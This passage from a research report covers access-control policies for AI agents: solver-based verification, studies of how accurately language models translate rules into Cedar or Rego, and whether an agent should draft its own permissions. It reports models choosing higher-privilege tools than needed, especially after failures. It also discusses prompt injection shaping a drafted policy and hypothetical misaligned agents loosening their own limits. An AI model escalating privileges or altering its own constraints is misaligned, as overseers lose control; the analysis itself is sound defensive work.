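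One example can also mislead. Refunds of $501 and $50,000 may both satisfy the formula, and the solver may return either. If it returns the $501 refund, which the manager would approve, the manager might then approve the change. A tool can reduce this risk by showing the whole condition or by looking for the largest refund that the change newly allows.

Edits can have the opposite effect from the one they seem to have. In one AWS example, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition limiting the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount, even though the longer list of conditions looks stricter. In another example, AWS splits one policy for a photo-sharing site into three tidier ones, including a rule that forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new set is less permissive,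 because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

An experiment supports showing people a policy's effects instead of its text. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked 41 graduate students and software engineers to compare an old policy with a new one that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. With only the text, 18 of them recognized that the new policy added no access, and 16 recognized that it removed none. With a summary of what each policy allowed, those numbers rose to 39 and 38.

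The participants saw summaries rather than single requests, so the study tests the idea behind change-impact analysis more than Margrave's form of it. They also all did each task first from the raw text and then with the summary, and Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice could explain slightly more than half of the gain.

### Counting what a policy allows

Comparing two policies shows that one allows more than the other, but not how much more. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) defines a policy's permissiveness as the number of requests it allows. The tool Quacky computes this number by counting the solutions of the policy's formula, whereas an ordinary solver stops at the first solution.

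The calculation is easy for refunds in whole dollars, where raising a limit from $500 to $800 allows 300 more amounts. File names can be any length, which would make the count infinite, so the analyst has to set a maximum. With names of up to 100 printable characters, a policy that allows every name is about 95<sup>8</sup>, or 6.6 quadrillion, times as permissive as one that allows only names starting with `reports/`.

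Almost none of those names belong to a real file. A change that allows access to one more file adds only one to the count, even if that file holds the payroll. Counting is therefore useful for spotting a stray wildcard but is a poor measure of danger.

It also can't establish by itself that a policy is too permissive, since that depends on what the policy should have allowed. Analysts have several reference points to choose from:

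| Reference point | "Too permissive" then means | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of the intended policy | It allows something the statement doesn't | Someone has to write the statement correctly |
| The previous version | It allows something it didn't before | The previous version may have been wrong |
| A fixed ceiling, such as "no public access" | It goes over the ceiling | The ceiling ignores what this company needs |
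| Past use | It allows more than people have used | Logs include misuse and miss rare needs |

*Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies* uses the last of these. Its tool, IAM-PolicyRefiner, looks for the tightest local edit of a policy that still permits every access in the log. It takes less than a minute per role, and the edited policies also allowed requests held back from the log as a test. But held-back requests from the same period are likely to be ordinary ones, so the test gives little evidence about whether the edited policies keep emergency permissions that nobody has needed yet.

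Even a check for whether a policy is "public" needs a reference point. According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, a policy can count as public in Zelkova if it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. A person had to choose that number before the solver could prove whether a policy exceeds it.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a policy is more informative when the person who states the property to be proved didn't write the policy. Suppose a company's handbook lets support agents refund up to $200 without a manager, but an engineer misreads the limit as $500 and uses that number in both the policy and the property. The engineer can then correctly prove that no support agent can refund more than $500 in a single request, but an agent can still refund $450 without a manager. If someone else had written the property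 from the handbook, the solver would have reported a violation, such as the $450 refund.

Proofs also don't check whether the facts in a request are correct. Cutler and colleagues note that the application supplies Cedar's data about people and resources. If the staff database still lists a former manager as a manager, that person can approve their own $2,000 refund, even though the proof that the policy lets only managers issue large refunds still holds.

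When an agent calls a tool, the model supplies some of the facts that the policy checks. AWS shows a policy that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and describes it as certain to deny any such refund. But the policy reads the date from `context.input.orderDate`, which the model fills in, as it would `managerApproved`. If the model gives last week's date for a two-year-old order, the refund goes through unless the tool checks the date itself. A solver could prove only that the gateway denies refunds whose *stated* order date is too old.

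Some actions, like the deletion command at PocketOS, never reach the policy. A proof that no agent could delete a production database through a gateway would have remained valid even though the PocketOS agent deleted one. The Cedar tools also can't analyze limits that depend on several requests, such as a daily total, because they don't cover Dogwood's conditions.

### Checks that need no knowledge of intent

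Defenders of automated analysis can reply that much of it works without anyone stating what the organization wants. Hardly any company wants strangers to write to its internal message queues, and nobody deliberately writes a rule that can never apply. A vendor can build checks for these problems once and run them for every customer. S3 analyses millions of policies a day to block public access, according to *Block Public Access* (2020).

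These checks catch mistakes that careful readers miss. Backes and colleagues describe two policies for a message queue that both appear to accept messages from only one source. The second uses an operator called `ForAllValues`, which tests the source only if the request names one. A request that names no source passes, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova's built-in check correctly marks the first policy as closed and the second as open. A search for suspicious wildcards would treat them alike, since both allow any caller and rely on the condition to narrow access.

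Cedar's tools look for faults inside a policy set, some of them close relatives of the firewall anomalies described earlier. AWS gives three examples involving refunds and discounts:

| Policy | Fault |
|---|---|
| Permit refunds if the customer's tier is Gold *and* Platinum | No customer has both tiers, so the rule never applies |
| Permit a discount if the quantity is at least 100 *or* below 100 | Every quantity qualifies, so the condition does nothing |
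| Permit Gold refunds under $100, and forbid Gold refunds under $500 | The prohibition cancels the permission |

Whoever wrote the first policy probably meant "or". When someone attaches policies to AWS's agent gateway, the service analyses the whole set. If it finds an error of this sort, it rejects the change with an explanation.

The reply is strong because these checks require almost nothing from the customer and the errors are real. The checks do assume what the customer wants, and that assumption is right for nearly everyone. But a company that hosts its website's pictures in S3 may want those files to be public, and a rule that always permits an action may be deliberate if the action is looking up opening hours.

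The guess is also too general to catch many expensive mistakes. At Capital One, the firewall's role belonged to the bank, so a check for public access would not have flagged it. The refund policy without its $1,000 cap would also pass, since it grants no public access, contains no contradiction, and has no rule that cancels another.

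## How accurately models translate rules into policy

Companies can now use language models to translate their rules into Cedar or another formal language. Published accuracy figures for this task range from 15% to more than 99%, largely because researchers measure different things. Many call a policy "valid" if the policy engine accepts it. This is a much weaker standard than validation, which checks that the policy matches what the organization meant. A policy is "faithful" if it allows and denies the same actions as the written rule. Current models nearly always produce valid policies once they can see the compiler's error messages, but they produce faithful ones less often.

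### From a sentence to a tested policy

Most systems break the translation into steps. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe a typical pipeline:

1. Split the text. A sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes two rules, each of which names the nurses instead of using a pronoun.
2. Extract the parts of each rule: who may or may not do what, to which resource, under what condition and for what purpose.
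3. Match the names to a schema, a list of the roles, actions and resources that the organization's systems recognize.
4. Generate the policy from the extracted parts.
5. Compile it. If the compiler or a style checker objects, the model sees the messages and tries again, up to three times.
6. Test it with some requests that it should allow and others that it should refuse.

A mistake in an early step can persist through all the later ones. If the model misses a condition in step 2, the policy won't contain it, and the omission won't cause a compiler error. Tests built from the same extracted parts won't check for the condition either.

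The schema can also lose a distinction that the rule depends on. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets band members download tracks from a new album. The compiler accepts a version whose schema records only that a user has the role "band member", but members of any band can then download the album. It also accepts a version whose schema records who belongs to which band, which lets the policy admit only members of the musician's band.

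### Four faults that compile

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who work at Apple, list four faults that get past both the compiler and the style checker. Their system writes Rego, the language of an open-source policy engine called Open Policy Agent. Suppose the written rule is "customers may cancel their own pending orders" and the model produces this:

```
package orders

default allow := false

allow if {
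  input.subject.role == "customer"
  input.action == "cancel"
  input.resource.type == "order"
  # missing: input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
  # missing: input.resource.status == "pending"
}
```

The rule allows an action only if every line inside the braces is true. The model kept the customer, the action and the order but dropped the conditions "own" and "pending", so any customer can cancel anyone's order, even after it has shipped. The two comments show what a correct version would add, but real output would not have them to alert a reader.

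A model can also widen the subject of a rule, for example by replacing "the assigned nurse" with anyone who has the role "nurse". Hurried programmers make the same substitution when the system doesn't record assignments.

A model may also leave out a prohibition. Given the rule "contractors may not export customer data", it may write a policy that refuses everything by default and never mentions contractors. This policy initially stops contractors from exporting the data. But if someone later lets everyone with a staff account export data, contractors who have staff accounts can export it too, because no rule specifically forbids it.

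Finally, the model may omit the line `default allow := false`. A request that matches no rule then returns "undefined" instead of "false", and an enforcement point that doesn't treat "undefined" as a denial may let the request through.

### What "50.3% correct" meant

To see how much the pipeline helps, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave Claude (version unspecified) 372 access rules from a public research dataset. In one condition, Claude received each rule in a single prompt that asked for valid Rego, and in the other it worked inside the pipeline.

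| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for which it produced a policy | 77 of 372 | 206 of 372 |
| Policies counted as correct | 57 (15.3% of 372) | 187 (50.3% of 372) |
| Correct among the 77 rules that both translated | 57 (74.0%) | 70 (90.9%) |
| Prohibition present, where the rule had one | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership condition present, where the rule had one | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
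| Status condition present, where the rule had one | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Most of the gap between the single prompt's 15.3% and the pipeline's 50.3% comes from rules for which the single prompt produced no policy. Where both methods produced one, the pipeline led by 13 policies out of 77. A user who got no policy would presumably ask again, and not every model has this problem. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, used without a pipeline in an experiment by Vatsa and colleagues, wrote a policy for all 200 requirements. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's pipeline also rejected 166 rules for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the dataset lists all three for every rule.

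A policy counted as correct if it compiled, satisfied the style checker and passed both kinds of test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that this is not the same as matching the rule's full meaning. The style checker can fail a policy that works, and 12 of the 77 single-prompt policies failed it. The tests can pass a policy that doesn't work, because they come from the parts the model extracted. If a test request lacks something the policy requires, the pipeline also adds it to the request, so a policy with an invented condition could still pass.

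The perfect scores for ownership and status are based on five and nine policies, respectively. Two checks also contributed much to these scores. They search the rule for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" and send the policy back if the matching condition is missing. The checks are sensible, but they don't help with conditions that have no check, such as "during business hours".

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy described an earlier version of the system in *Prose2Policy (P2P)* in March 2026. It has the same four modules and they tested it on the same dataset, so its results are not independent evidence. They do show how much the score depends on the tests. Of the 371 policies that compiled, 82.2% passed the tests of requests they should allow when a model wrote the tests, but 62.1% of the same policies passed when fixed rules wrote them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures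 to the tests. Nearly all the policies passed the tests of requests they should refuse, though a policy that refuses everything would pass those too.

### Valid policies that misread the rule

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) clearly separates validity from fidelity. In the study, an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, filled in a template for each of 714 sentences from the requirements of health-record, course-registration and conference systems, and ordinary software turned the templates into a policy.

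When the model wrote without restrictions, 32 of its 714 outputs failed to compile. When a grammar restricted it to the template, all of them compiled. However, the share that exactly matched the reference answers rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%, so the grammar didn't make the model noticeably better at reading the rules.

Exact matching is also a harsh measure of fidelity, because it fails a translation for using `appointment_details` where the annotator wrote `appointment_detail`. Habib and colleagues therefore compared each output with its source sentence, without knowing which system produced it, and judged 95.7% of the outputs faithful.

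Only 77.0% had no problems. The rest of the faithful outputs had faults that Habib and colleagues class as minor, including names that are too general. Such a fault can be serious in an access policy. Elsewhere in the study, they count a rule as wrong if it opens a whole patient record when the sentence mentions only the patient's medical identifier.

Even a model that translates 95.7% of rules faithfully will make about two mistakes, on average, in a 50-rule rulebook. If errors occur independently, the chance that all 50 rules are faithful is 0.957<sup>50</sup>, or about 11%.

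An accurate translation can still lose its conditions when it is exported to the software that enforces it. NIST's Policy Machine, which enforced these policies, can't check conditions, so the ordinary export granted 98 of 715 permissions at all times instead of only when their conditions held. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions and lists them for the application to check.

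### Agreement falls as conditions accumulate

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, in which Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote policies for 228 public software projects from the projects' code, comments and documentation, with no separate list of rules. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, used the same material to write test requests and the expected decision for each. Each project used one of three policy languages, Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA (which grants access through relationships such as ownership).

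| | OpenFGA | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid after repair | 100% | 99.1–100% | 99–100% |
| Decisions that agreed with the tests | 98.2–99.6% | 82.0–86.5% | 76.3–80.2% |
| Sampled tests that human reviewers judged correct | 96.9% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Share of the policy that the tests exercised | 51–78% | 56–70% | 60–68% |

Mostofa and colleagues attribute the differences in agreement to complexity. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more.

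Valid policies are much easier to produce than correct ones because compiler error messages help models fix invalid policies but don't flag a policy that admits the wrong person. In a smaller trial, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 49 of 51 invalid policies when given the compiler's messages, but none when given three valid policies from other projects instead.

The agreement figures could be too low because some disagreements come from faulty tests. Reviewers rejected between 3% and 9% of the tests they sampled. The figures could also be too high because the tests left a large part of each policy untested. The tests also came from the same material as the policies, so both could repeat the same misreading.

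One case study shows that a policy is hard to judge without knowing the intent behind it. A photo-sharing project's own policy let one named user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The models' policies let any logged-in user view it, and they passed every test. Mostofa and colleagues think this extends access to the people the rule was meant for, and the album's name suggests they are right. But if the owner had wanted only JoePublic to see the album, the models' policies would allow too much access and still pass every test.

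### Comparing a policy with a known answer

Vatsa and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by creating the reference policies first. For each of 200 cases, software compiled a structured specification into a Cedar policy, and a language model rewrote the specification as a requirement in ordinary language. GPT-6-Luna then translated the requirement back into Cedar, and a solver checked whether the new policy allowed exactly the same requests as the original.

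The model's policy was equivalent to the original in 132 of 200 cases (66.0%) when it wrote the policy directly, and in 178 (89.0%) when it used AutoCedar. AutoCedar has the model state each requirement as a small separate condition, and a person or another model reviews each condition alongside its source sentence and approves or rejects it. Software combines the approved conditions into limits on which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. The model then writes the policy. If a solver finds a request for which the policy violates a limit, the model receives that request with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

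AutoCedar returned 197 policies, so 19 satisfied every limit but still differed from the correct policy. Presumably an approved condition was wrong, or the limits didn't cover something that the original policy specified. Approving small pieces makes such mistakes easier to spot but doesn't rule them out.

These requirements were also easier than a staff handbook in one respect, because they came from complete specifications that left nothing for the reader to fill in. Vatsa and colleagues also tried real requirements documents, for which the model had to devise its own schema. They put 316 requests to the resulting policies:

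| | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the schema could express | 253 | 270 |
| Of those, requests decided correctly | 109 | 268 |

Almost all of the direct method's wrong decisions concerned the health-record system. The resources and actions in its schema for that system were so general that the schema could express most requests but not the differences between them. The policy decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly, compared with 58 of 64 for the other two systems combined.

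The choice of model also matters. In 2025, Vatsa and colleagues reported that GPT-4 always wrote AWS policies with valid syntax, but when given a loose description, it usually wrote a policy that wrongly allowed some requests and wrongly refused others. That result is out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the 2026 studies also found policies that were valid but did not match the intended rules.

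### Translating the policy back into English

Companies can check a translation against the source text even without a correct policy to compare it with. In back-translation, software turns each formal rule into an English sentence, and a language model judges whether the source states that rule. Habib and colleagues combined this with five simple checks that use no model. One flags a source sentence containing "may" or "must" if the translation records no permission or duty.

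Of the 714 translations, 31 had serious errors, and the combined check found 26 of them. Their breakdown of the errors shows which kinds it missed:

| Error | Number | Found |
|---|---|---|
| A permission or duty recorded only as one thing containing another | 18 | 17 |
| Wrong trigger for a duty | 7 | 7 |
| Dropped condition | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong object | 1 | 0 |
| Empty source sentence | 1 | 1 |

The most common error occurs in sentences such as "the patient is presented with a list of appointments". The model records that the system contains the list but not that the patient may see it, so the patient loses access and will probably complain. A dropped condition grants too much access, which is harder to notice. The check caught only one of the four dropped conditions. That is a small sample, but the weakness makes sense because a rule without its condition still closely resembles its source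 sentence, so a judge can easily accept it.

Habib and colleagues also inserted 650 errors into existing policies, and the judge found 94.6% of them. The errors were of six kinds, including wrong actors, wrong actions and prohibitions turned into permissions. None were dropped conditions, so the 94.6% detection rate doesn't cover the fault that the check handled worst in real translations.

A judge from the same model family as the translator might miss the errors the translator makes. When Habib and colleagues replaced the judge with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the combined check found 24 of the 31 errors. With both judges, it missed four, one fewer than with Qwen alone. Adding a second model family therefore helped little here, perhaps because the remaining errors were hard for any judge to detect.

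The check would still save a reviewer a lot of reading, because it flagged only 75 of the 714 sentences. Of these, 26 had serious errors, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct. If someone had properly fixed every flagged error, five serious errors would have remained. At that rate, and again assuming errors are independent, a set of 50 rules would have about a 70% chance of having no serious errors, compared with 11% before the check.

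### Checking for missing rules and invented ones

Back-translation starts from the rules in the policy, so it can't find a requirement that the model skipped. Palumbo and colleagues, whose FORGE tool can also accept rules in ordinary language, therefore recommend checking in both directions. A coverage check confirms that every requirement in the text has at least one formal rule, and a faithfulness check confirms that the text justifies every formal rule. Palumbo and colleagues stress that FORGE's formal guarantee doesn't cover the translation.

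The faulty Rego policy above would pass the coverage check, because the sentence about cancelling orders has a rule. The faithfulness check should reject it, because the sentence doesn't justify cancelling other people's orders. But the judges in Habib and colleagues' study often got this kind of judgement wrong.

Language models often miss requirements in long documents. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, had models extract rules from four policy documents. The models' rules covered 55% of the passages in which people had found rules in articles of the EU's AI Act, and between 71% and 76% in the other three documents. Their system produced structured rules for testing AI systems, not access policies, but an access policy can't enforce a requirement that the models failed to extract.

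Palumbo and colleagues also translated long rulebooks for airline and retail customer service into formal rules and tested FORGE on them. Enforcing these rules with FORGE raised agents' task completion from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. A badly over-restrictive translation would probably have lowered these completion rates, but they don't measure whether a rule permits too much.

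### Policy authoring in AgentCore

The AgentCore feature that drafts Cedar policies from plain English follows a similar pipeline. It checks the names in each draft against the schema of the agent's tools. According to AWS, it then uses automated reasoning to look for policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that have conditions that can never be met. A later version also writes Dogwood policies from whole documents and returns each policy with the sentence it came from.

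In its descriptions of the feature, AWS gives no figure for how often the drafts match the source text. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* attributes the company's published figure of "up to 99% verification accuracy" to a service that checks whether AI answers are correct, and only where the translation into logic is unambiguous. The figure does not measure the accuracy of policy authoring.

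In its post on the Dogwood version, AWS prints several policies that the feature produced. One comes from a rule that begins "Do not initiate a transfer unless" and requires an identity check on the caller, for the same account, in the past 15 minutes. Shortened, the feature's translation and a stricter alternative look like this:

```
// What the feature produced
permit (principal, action == Action::"initiate_transfer", resource)
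when temporal { /* identity verified for this account within 15 minutes */ };

// An alternative that keeps the prohibition
forbid (principal, action == Action::"initiate_transfer", resource)
unless temporal { /* the same condition */ };
```

The rule forbids transfers when nobody has verified the caller, but the drafted policy only permits transfers when someone has. If no other policy allows transfers, the draft blocks the same unverified transfers that a forbid policy would. But if another team adds a policy that lets branch managers make transfers, a manager's agent can skip the identity check, because the new policy is enough to permit the transfer and no forbid policy overrides it. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe this missing prohibition. A reviewer who compares the draft with the sentence it came from may not notice the problem, since the condition itself is right.

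The same post shows how the feature fills a gap in a rule's wording. The rule caps the amount "transferred" in 12 hours at $50,000 but doesn't specify whether failed attempts count. The feature counts every attempt, which AWS calls the safer reading, but that may be the wrong reading for a customer whose large transfer failed twice for technical reasons. AWS advises authors to state whether they mean the attempt or the outcome, give exact time windows, and specify whether a limit applies to each caller or each account, all of which an engineer would also need to know to write the policy by hand.

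AWS also tells customers to review the drafts, because its validation doesn't confirm that a policy says what its author meant.

### The missing comparison with people

These studies don't show whether a model makes more mistakes than the engineer who would otherwise do this work, which would help a company decide whether to use one. None of them compared policies that engineers and a model had translated from the same written rules, using the same scoring for both.

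Mostofa and colleagues made the nearest comparison by running the projects' existing policies through the same official validators as the models' policies. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the existing policies failed, depending on the language. The models' policies failed far less often, even before the models received any error messages.

But the developers hadn't written those files for a test, and some failures were unrelated to access. In one project, four files became valid when the researchers added a small configuration file. The result also concerns only validity. In 20 Cedar projects where all the developers' policies were valid, the models' policies made the same decision as the developers' on 84–87% of test requests. The comparison doesn't show whose policies were right when the decisions differed.

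Datla and colleagues write that their system's rules "closely match strong human baselines". The people in that study wrote the reference answers, with two annotators for each passage and a senior reviewer to settle disagreements. A model scored against those answers can at best match them.

People also make mistakes when they translate rules, as the experiments with speed limits, copyright and bankruptcy law showed, so a model could make a fair number of mistakes and still match a typical programmer. But those experiments used different rules and measures, so their error rates can't be compared with 89% or 95.7%.

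Researchers could fairly compare engineers with the model on the 200 cases from Vatsa and colleagues by giving both the same requirements, schemas and compiler messages and scoring both with the solver. At work, engineers can also ask the person who wrote the rule what it means, an advantage this test would leave out.

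## Whether a model should help write the policy that binds it

The tool that drafts a company's refund policy and the agent that issues the refunds can run on the same model. Some coding agents suggest changes to their own permission rules. In both cases, a model works within limits it helped set. A low error rate doesn't settle whether that is acceptable, just as a bookkeeper's accuracy doesn't make them the right person to approve their own expenses.

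### The case for

The argument for letting the model help has three premises:

1. People write policies for agents badly, or don't write them at all.
2. The model knows what a task needs.
3. Somebody can check the model's draft before it takes effect.

There is plenty of evidence that people write policies badly, including the very broad allow rules that many Claude Code users write. In *Learning In Public*, a developer new to Claude Code admits to having been "overly permissive" and building up a settings file full of redundant and unnecessary entries, then asks Claude to clean it up. Agents also need more policies than people can write by hand, such as a new one each time a colleague wants an email summarized. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions once, whereas an agent's permissions have to be predicted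 from each new request.

This shows that people need help writing policies, but the help doesn't have to come from the model that will act under the policy. A vendor's defaults, a library of templates or a different model might work just as well.

Some of the permissions a task needs become clear only during the task, so a model can't always list them beforehand, even though it seems well placed to do so after reading the request and the tool descriptions and just before planning the work. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, treat any action outside the minimal set for a request as an escalation of privilege, and concede that this set is "often not known in advance". *Trident* (2026), which proposes a design for securing agents, gives the extreme example of a user who says only "Do what Jane's email says". Even a model that knows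 which permissions would be enough may ask for more.

Checking a draft is easier than writing one, and as the $50,000 refund example showed, the checker doesn't need to know how to read Cedar. But as with proofs, someone other than the model has to write the statement that the draft is checked against, so checking is easier only where a person has independently stated part of the intent. Stating that part is less work than writing the policy, since one sentence about refunds above $200 can be used to check a dozen rules.

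### Do models choose the narrowest tool that works?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), the June study mentioned earlier, found that six of 11 models used a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of 544 scenarios. Each simulated scenario gave a model a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with higher ones. For a question about a calendar, for instance, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also open the user's email and files. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 (itself one of the models tested) and then human reviewers checked that any of the six tools could do the job, so a model that chose a higher-privilege tool didn't need it. The researchers also made the low-privilege tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, to see whether the model would try another low-privilege tool or switch to a higher-privilege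 one.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%. Among the unnecessarily powerful tools, the models most often chose those that gave them administrator authority or skipped a safety check, and least often those that only reached more users or systems.

Most of GPT-5.2's lapses came after failures:

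| When GPT-5.2 first used a higher-privilege tool | Scenarios out of 544 |
|---|---|
| Straight away | 5 |
| After trying one low-privilege tool | 13 |
| After trying two low-privilege tools | 35 |

Some of those 35 choices are defensible. After two connection errors, a person might also switch to a broader tool, though the study counts this as a lapse because a third narrow tool remained untried. But an agent would also be likely to ask for wider permissions after repeated failures. The pattern suggests that a capable model can judge its needs fairly well before it starts work, but less well once something has gone wrong. This is an inference, because the models in the study chose tools and did not write policies. Newer models may also do better.

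Instructions to use low-privilege tools helped only a little once tools began to fail, while extra training on such choices helped substantially. No attacker was involved, so these results are evidence against the assumption on which Ji and colleagues based their defence, that agents don't escalate their privileges "unless prompted by external adversarial input".

### The case against

The oldest objection comes from separation of duties, the principle that work should be divided so that one person's mistake or dishonesty is not enough to cause harm. An agent that sets its own limits removes that protection. Accountants relied on the principle long before computers, and in 1987 David Clark and David Wilson built it into a model of commercial computer security in which whoever certifies a procedure may not also carry it out. It is also control AC-5 in NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US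 government's catalogue of security controls, under which organizations must identify the duties that need separating and assign access accordingly.

Separation of duties still allows a model to propose policy. Employees routinely request their own access, often because they know best what they need. The duties stay separate as long as the draft has no force until someone else approves it, and that person really decides. If the approver accepts nearly everything, whoever wrote the draft has in effect set the policy.

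A shared misreading is harder to guard against. Suppose one model misreads 4% of a company's rules when drafting the policy, and a different model, which also reads the handbook, independently misreads 4% when acting. An agent that reads a rule correctly won't do what a faulty policy wrongly allows, and the gateway will stop an agent that misreads a rule if the policy is correct. A rule therefore fails only when both models misread it, which happens for about 0.16% of rules. If the same model does both jobs and makes the same mistakes each time, the figure is 4%, or 25 times as high.

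Using a different model may not bring the figure down to 0.16%, since models can share errors. In the back-translation tests by Habib and colleagues, adding a judge from a second model family caught only one additional serious error. A policy with a shared misreading is no worse than no policy, because it still stops the agent when a planted instruction leads it to do something the policy forbids. It does harm if the company drops another safeguard because it believes the policy covers the case.

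Untrusted text can also influence the policy a model drafts. If the model reads an email while deciding what it may do, it can adopt a permission from the email, and the resulting policy will then allow what the sender wanted. Writing the policy before the model reads anything an outsider could have written prevents this, but it rules out tasks whose requirements are in the email.

Finally, reviewers may defer to a fluent draft that gives a plausible reason for every rule. In the bankruptcy experiment, programmers treated the law students' outlines as authoritative even where they were incomplete. Reviewers would also defer to drafts by human colleagues, and none of the studies covered here shows that they examine a model's draft less carefully than a person's. This risk is therefore a reason to change how people review policies, whoever writes them.

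### Three models and one refund rule

In its March 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: an honest mistake, overeagerness, prompt injection and a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goal. Anthropic said it did not see misaligned models in practice at the time but evaluates every release for them. All four reasons except prompt injection are useful hypothetical cases for thinking about policy that a model writes for itself.

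Suppose a company's handbook says that refunds above $200 require a manager's approval, and the company asks its refund agent to draft the policy the agent will work under.

Suppose an honest model misreads the rule and applies the refund limit to each item rather than to the whole order, so a customer who returns five $150 items gets $750 without a manager's approval. If the company asks the model to list its assumptions, it may well include "the limit applies per item", but not if it never noticed that there was a choice. A person who sees the $750 refund among the requests the draft allows would catch the mistake either way.

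An honest model may still give itself extra permissions for convenience. For example, it might interpret the refund limit correctly but also let itself edit any order, because the refund tool sometimes times out and editing the order avoids the delay. Asking the model to justify this permission is less useful, since its explanation is true and sounds reasonable. The company can learn more by running ordinary refunds under a narrower policy and checking what the agent fails to do without the permission.

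If a model has aims of its own, the company can't treat anything the model contributes as evidence that the policy is safe, including the draft, the reasons for it, the tests and any assurance that the rule is clear. The only remaining safeguards are those that people or other programs control.

| Safeguard | Misreads the rule | Prefers convenience | Has aims of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lists its assumptions and doubts | Helps if the model notices the choice | Helps a little | Unreliable |
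| The model drafts before reading untrusted text | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A different model reviews the draft | Helps unless it misreads the rule in the same way | Helps | Helps only if the reviewing model is trustworthy |
| A person reviews requests the draft newly allows | Helps if the person knows the intent | Helps if the person asks whether the task needs them | Helps, but the person must work from the handbook |
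| A solver checks a property someone else wrote | Works for what the property covers | Works for what the property covers | Works for what the property covers |
| A ceiling the model can't change | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

The last two safeguards work equally well in every column because neither depends on the model's honesty or good judgement. A ceiling still permits everything below it, so an agent could issue any number of small refunds if the ceiling sets no daily total. A company can test a ceiling by asking whether it would accept the result if the agent used every permission under it for a purpose the company opposes.

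### Suggesting allow rules from past sessions

Existing systems give the model different amounts of control. According to Anthropic's command reference, Claude Code's `/fewer-permission-prompts` command scans the user's transcripts for common read-only commands and tool calls, then adds a list of them to the project's allow rules. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* reports that the command looks at up to 50 recent sessions across all the user's projects, leaves out anything that could run arbitrary code, and presents up to 20 items that came up at least three times.

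Those filters remove the worst allow rules, such as blanket permission to run Python. The remaining rules reflect the user's habits, so they have the weaknesses of any policy derived from usage logs. For example, reading log files may be harmless in the project where the user did it most, but less so in one whose logs contain customers' addresses. Anthropic's documentation gives no figure for how often the suggestions match what users want.

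According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's setup checkup also offers to pre-approve read-only commands "that you frequently deny". A user may keep denying a command out of habit, or because they don't want the agent to run it. Claude applies the checkup's fixes only after the user confirms them, so the user can still reject an unwanted pre-approval.

Other parts of Claude Code prevent the model from making the final decision. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, the surrounding software enforces the rules regardless of the model's instructions. A permission prompt offers "don't ask again" only when it can show everything the saved rule would allow. In auto mode, the classifier's default rules include blocking the agent from changing its own permission settings.

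### Writing the policy before reading anything untrusted

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tool documentation and facts the developer has marked as trusted, such as the names of the user's folders, but never the contents of emails or files. Ordinary software then checks each of the agent's actions against the policy.

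One example request is to find unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. Put into plain words, the model's rule for sending email is:

```
send_email is allowed if
  the sender contains     "alice"
  the recipient contains  "@work.com"
  the subject contains    "urgent"
```

In the model's written reason for the rule, the recipient must be one of the users in the work email list. The rule accepts anyone at the company, and even an outside address such as `eve@work.com.example.net`, because it contains the required text. It also refuses a reply whose subject is "URGENT", because it matches only lowercase text. A reviewer who read only the reason would think they were approving a narrower policy than the one in force. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to make sure reasons and rules match.

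They tried the design on 20 office tasks that they had written themselves:

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average | Blocked a planted request to forward emails when the task didn't call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | yes |
| Written by the model for each task | 12.0 | yes |

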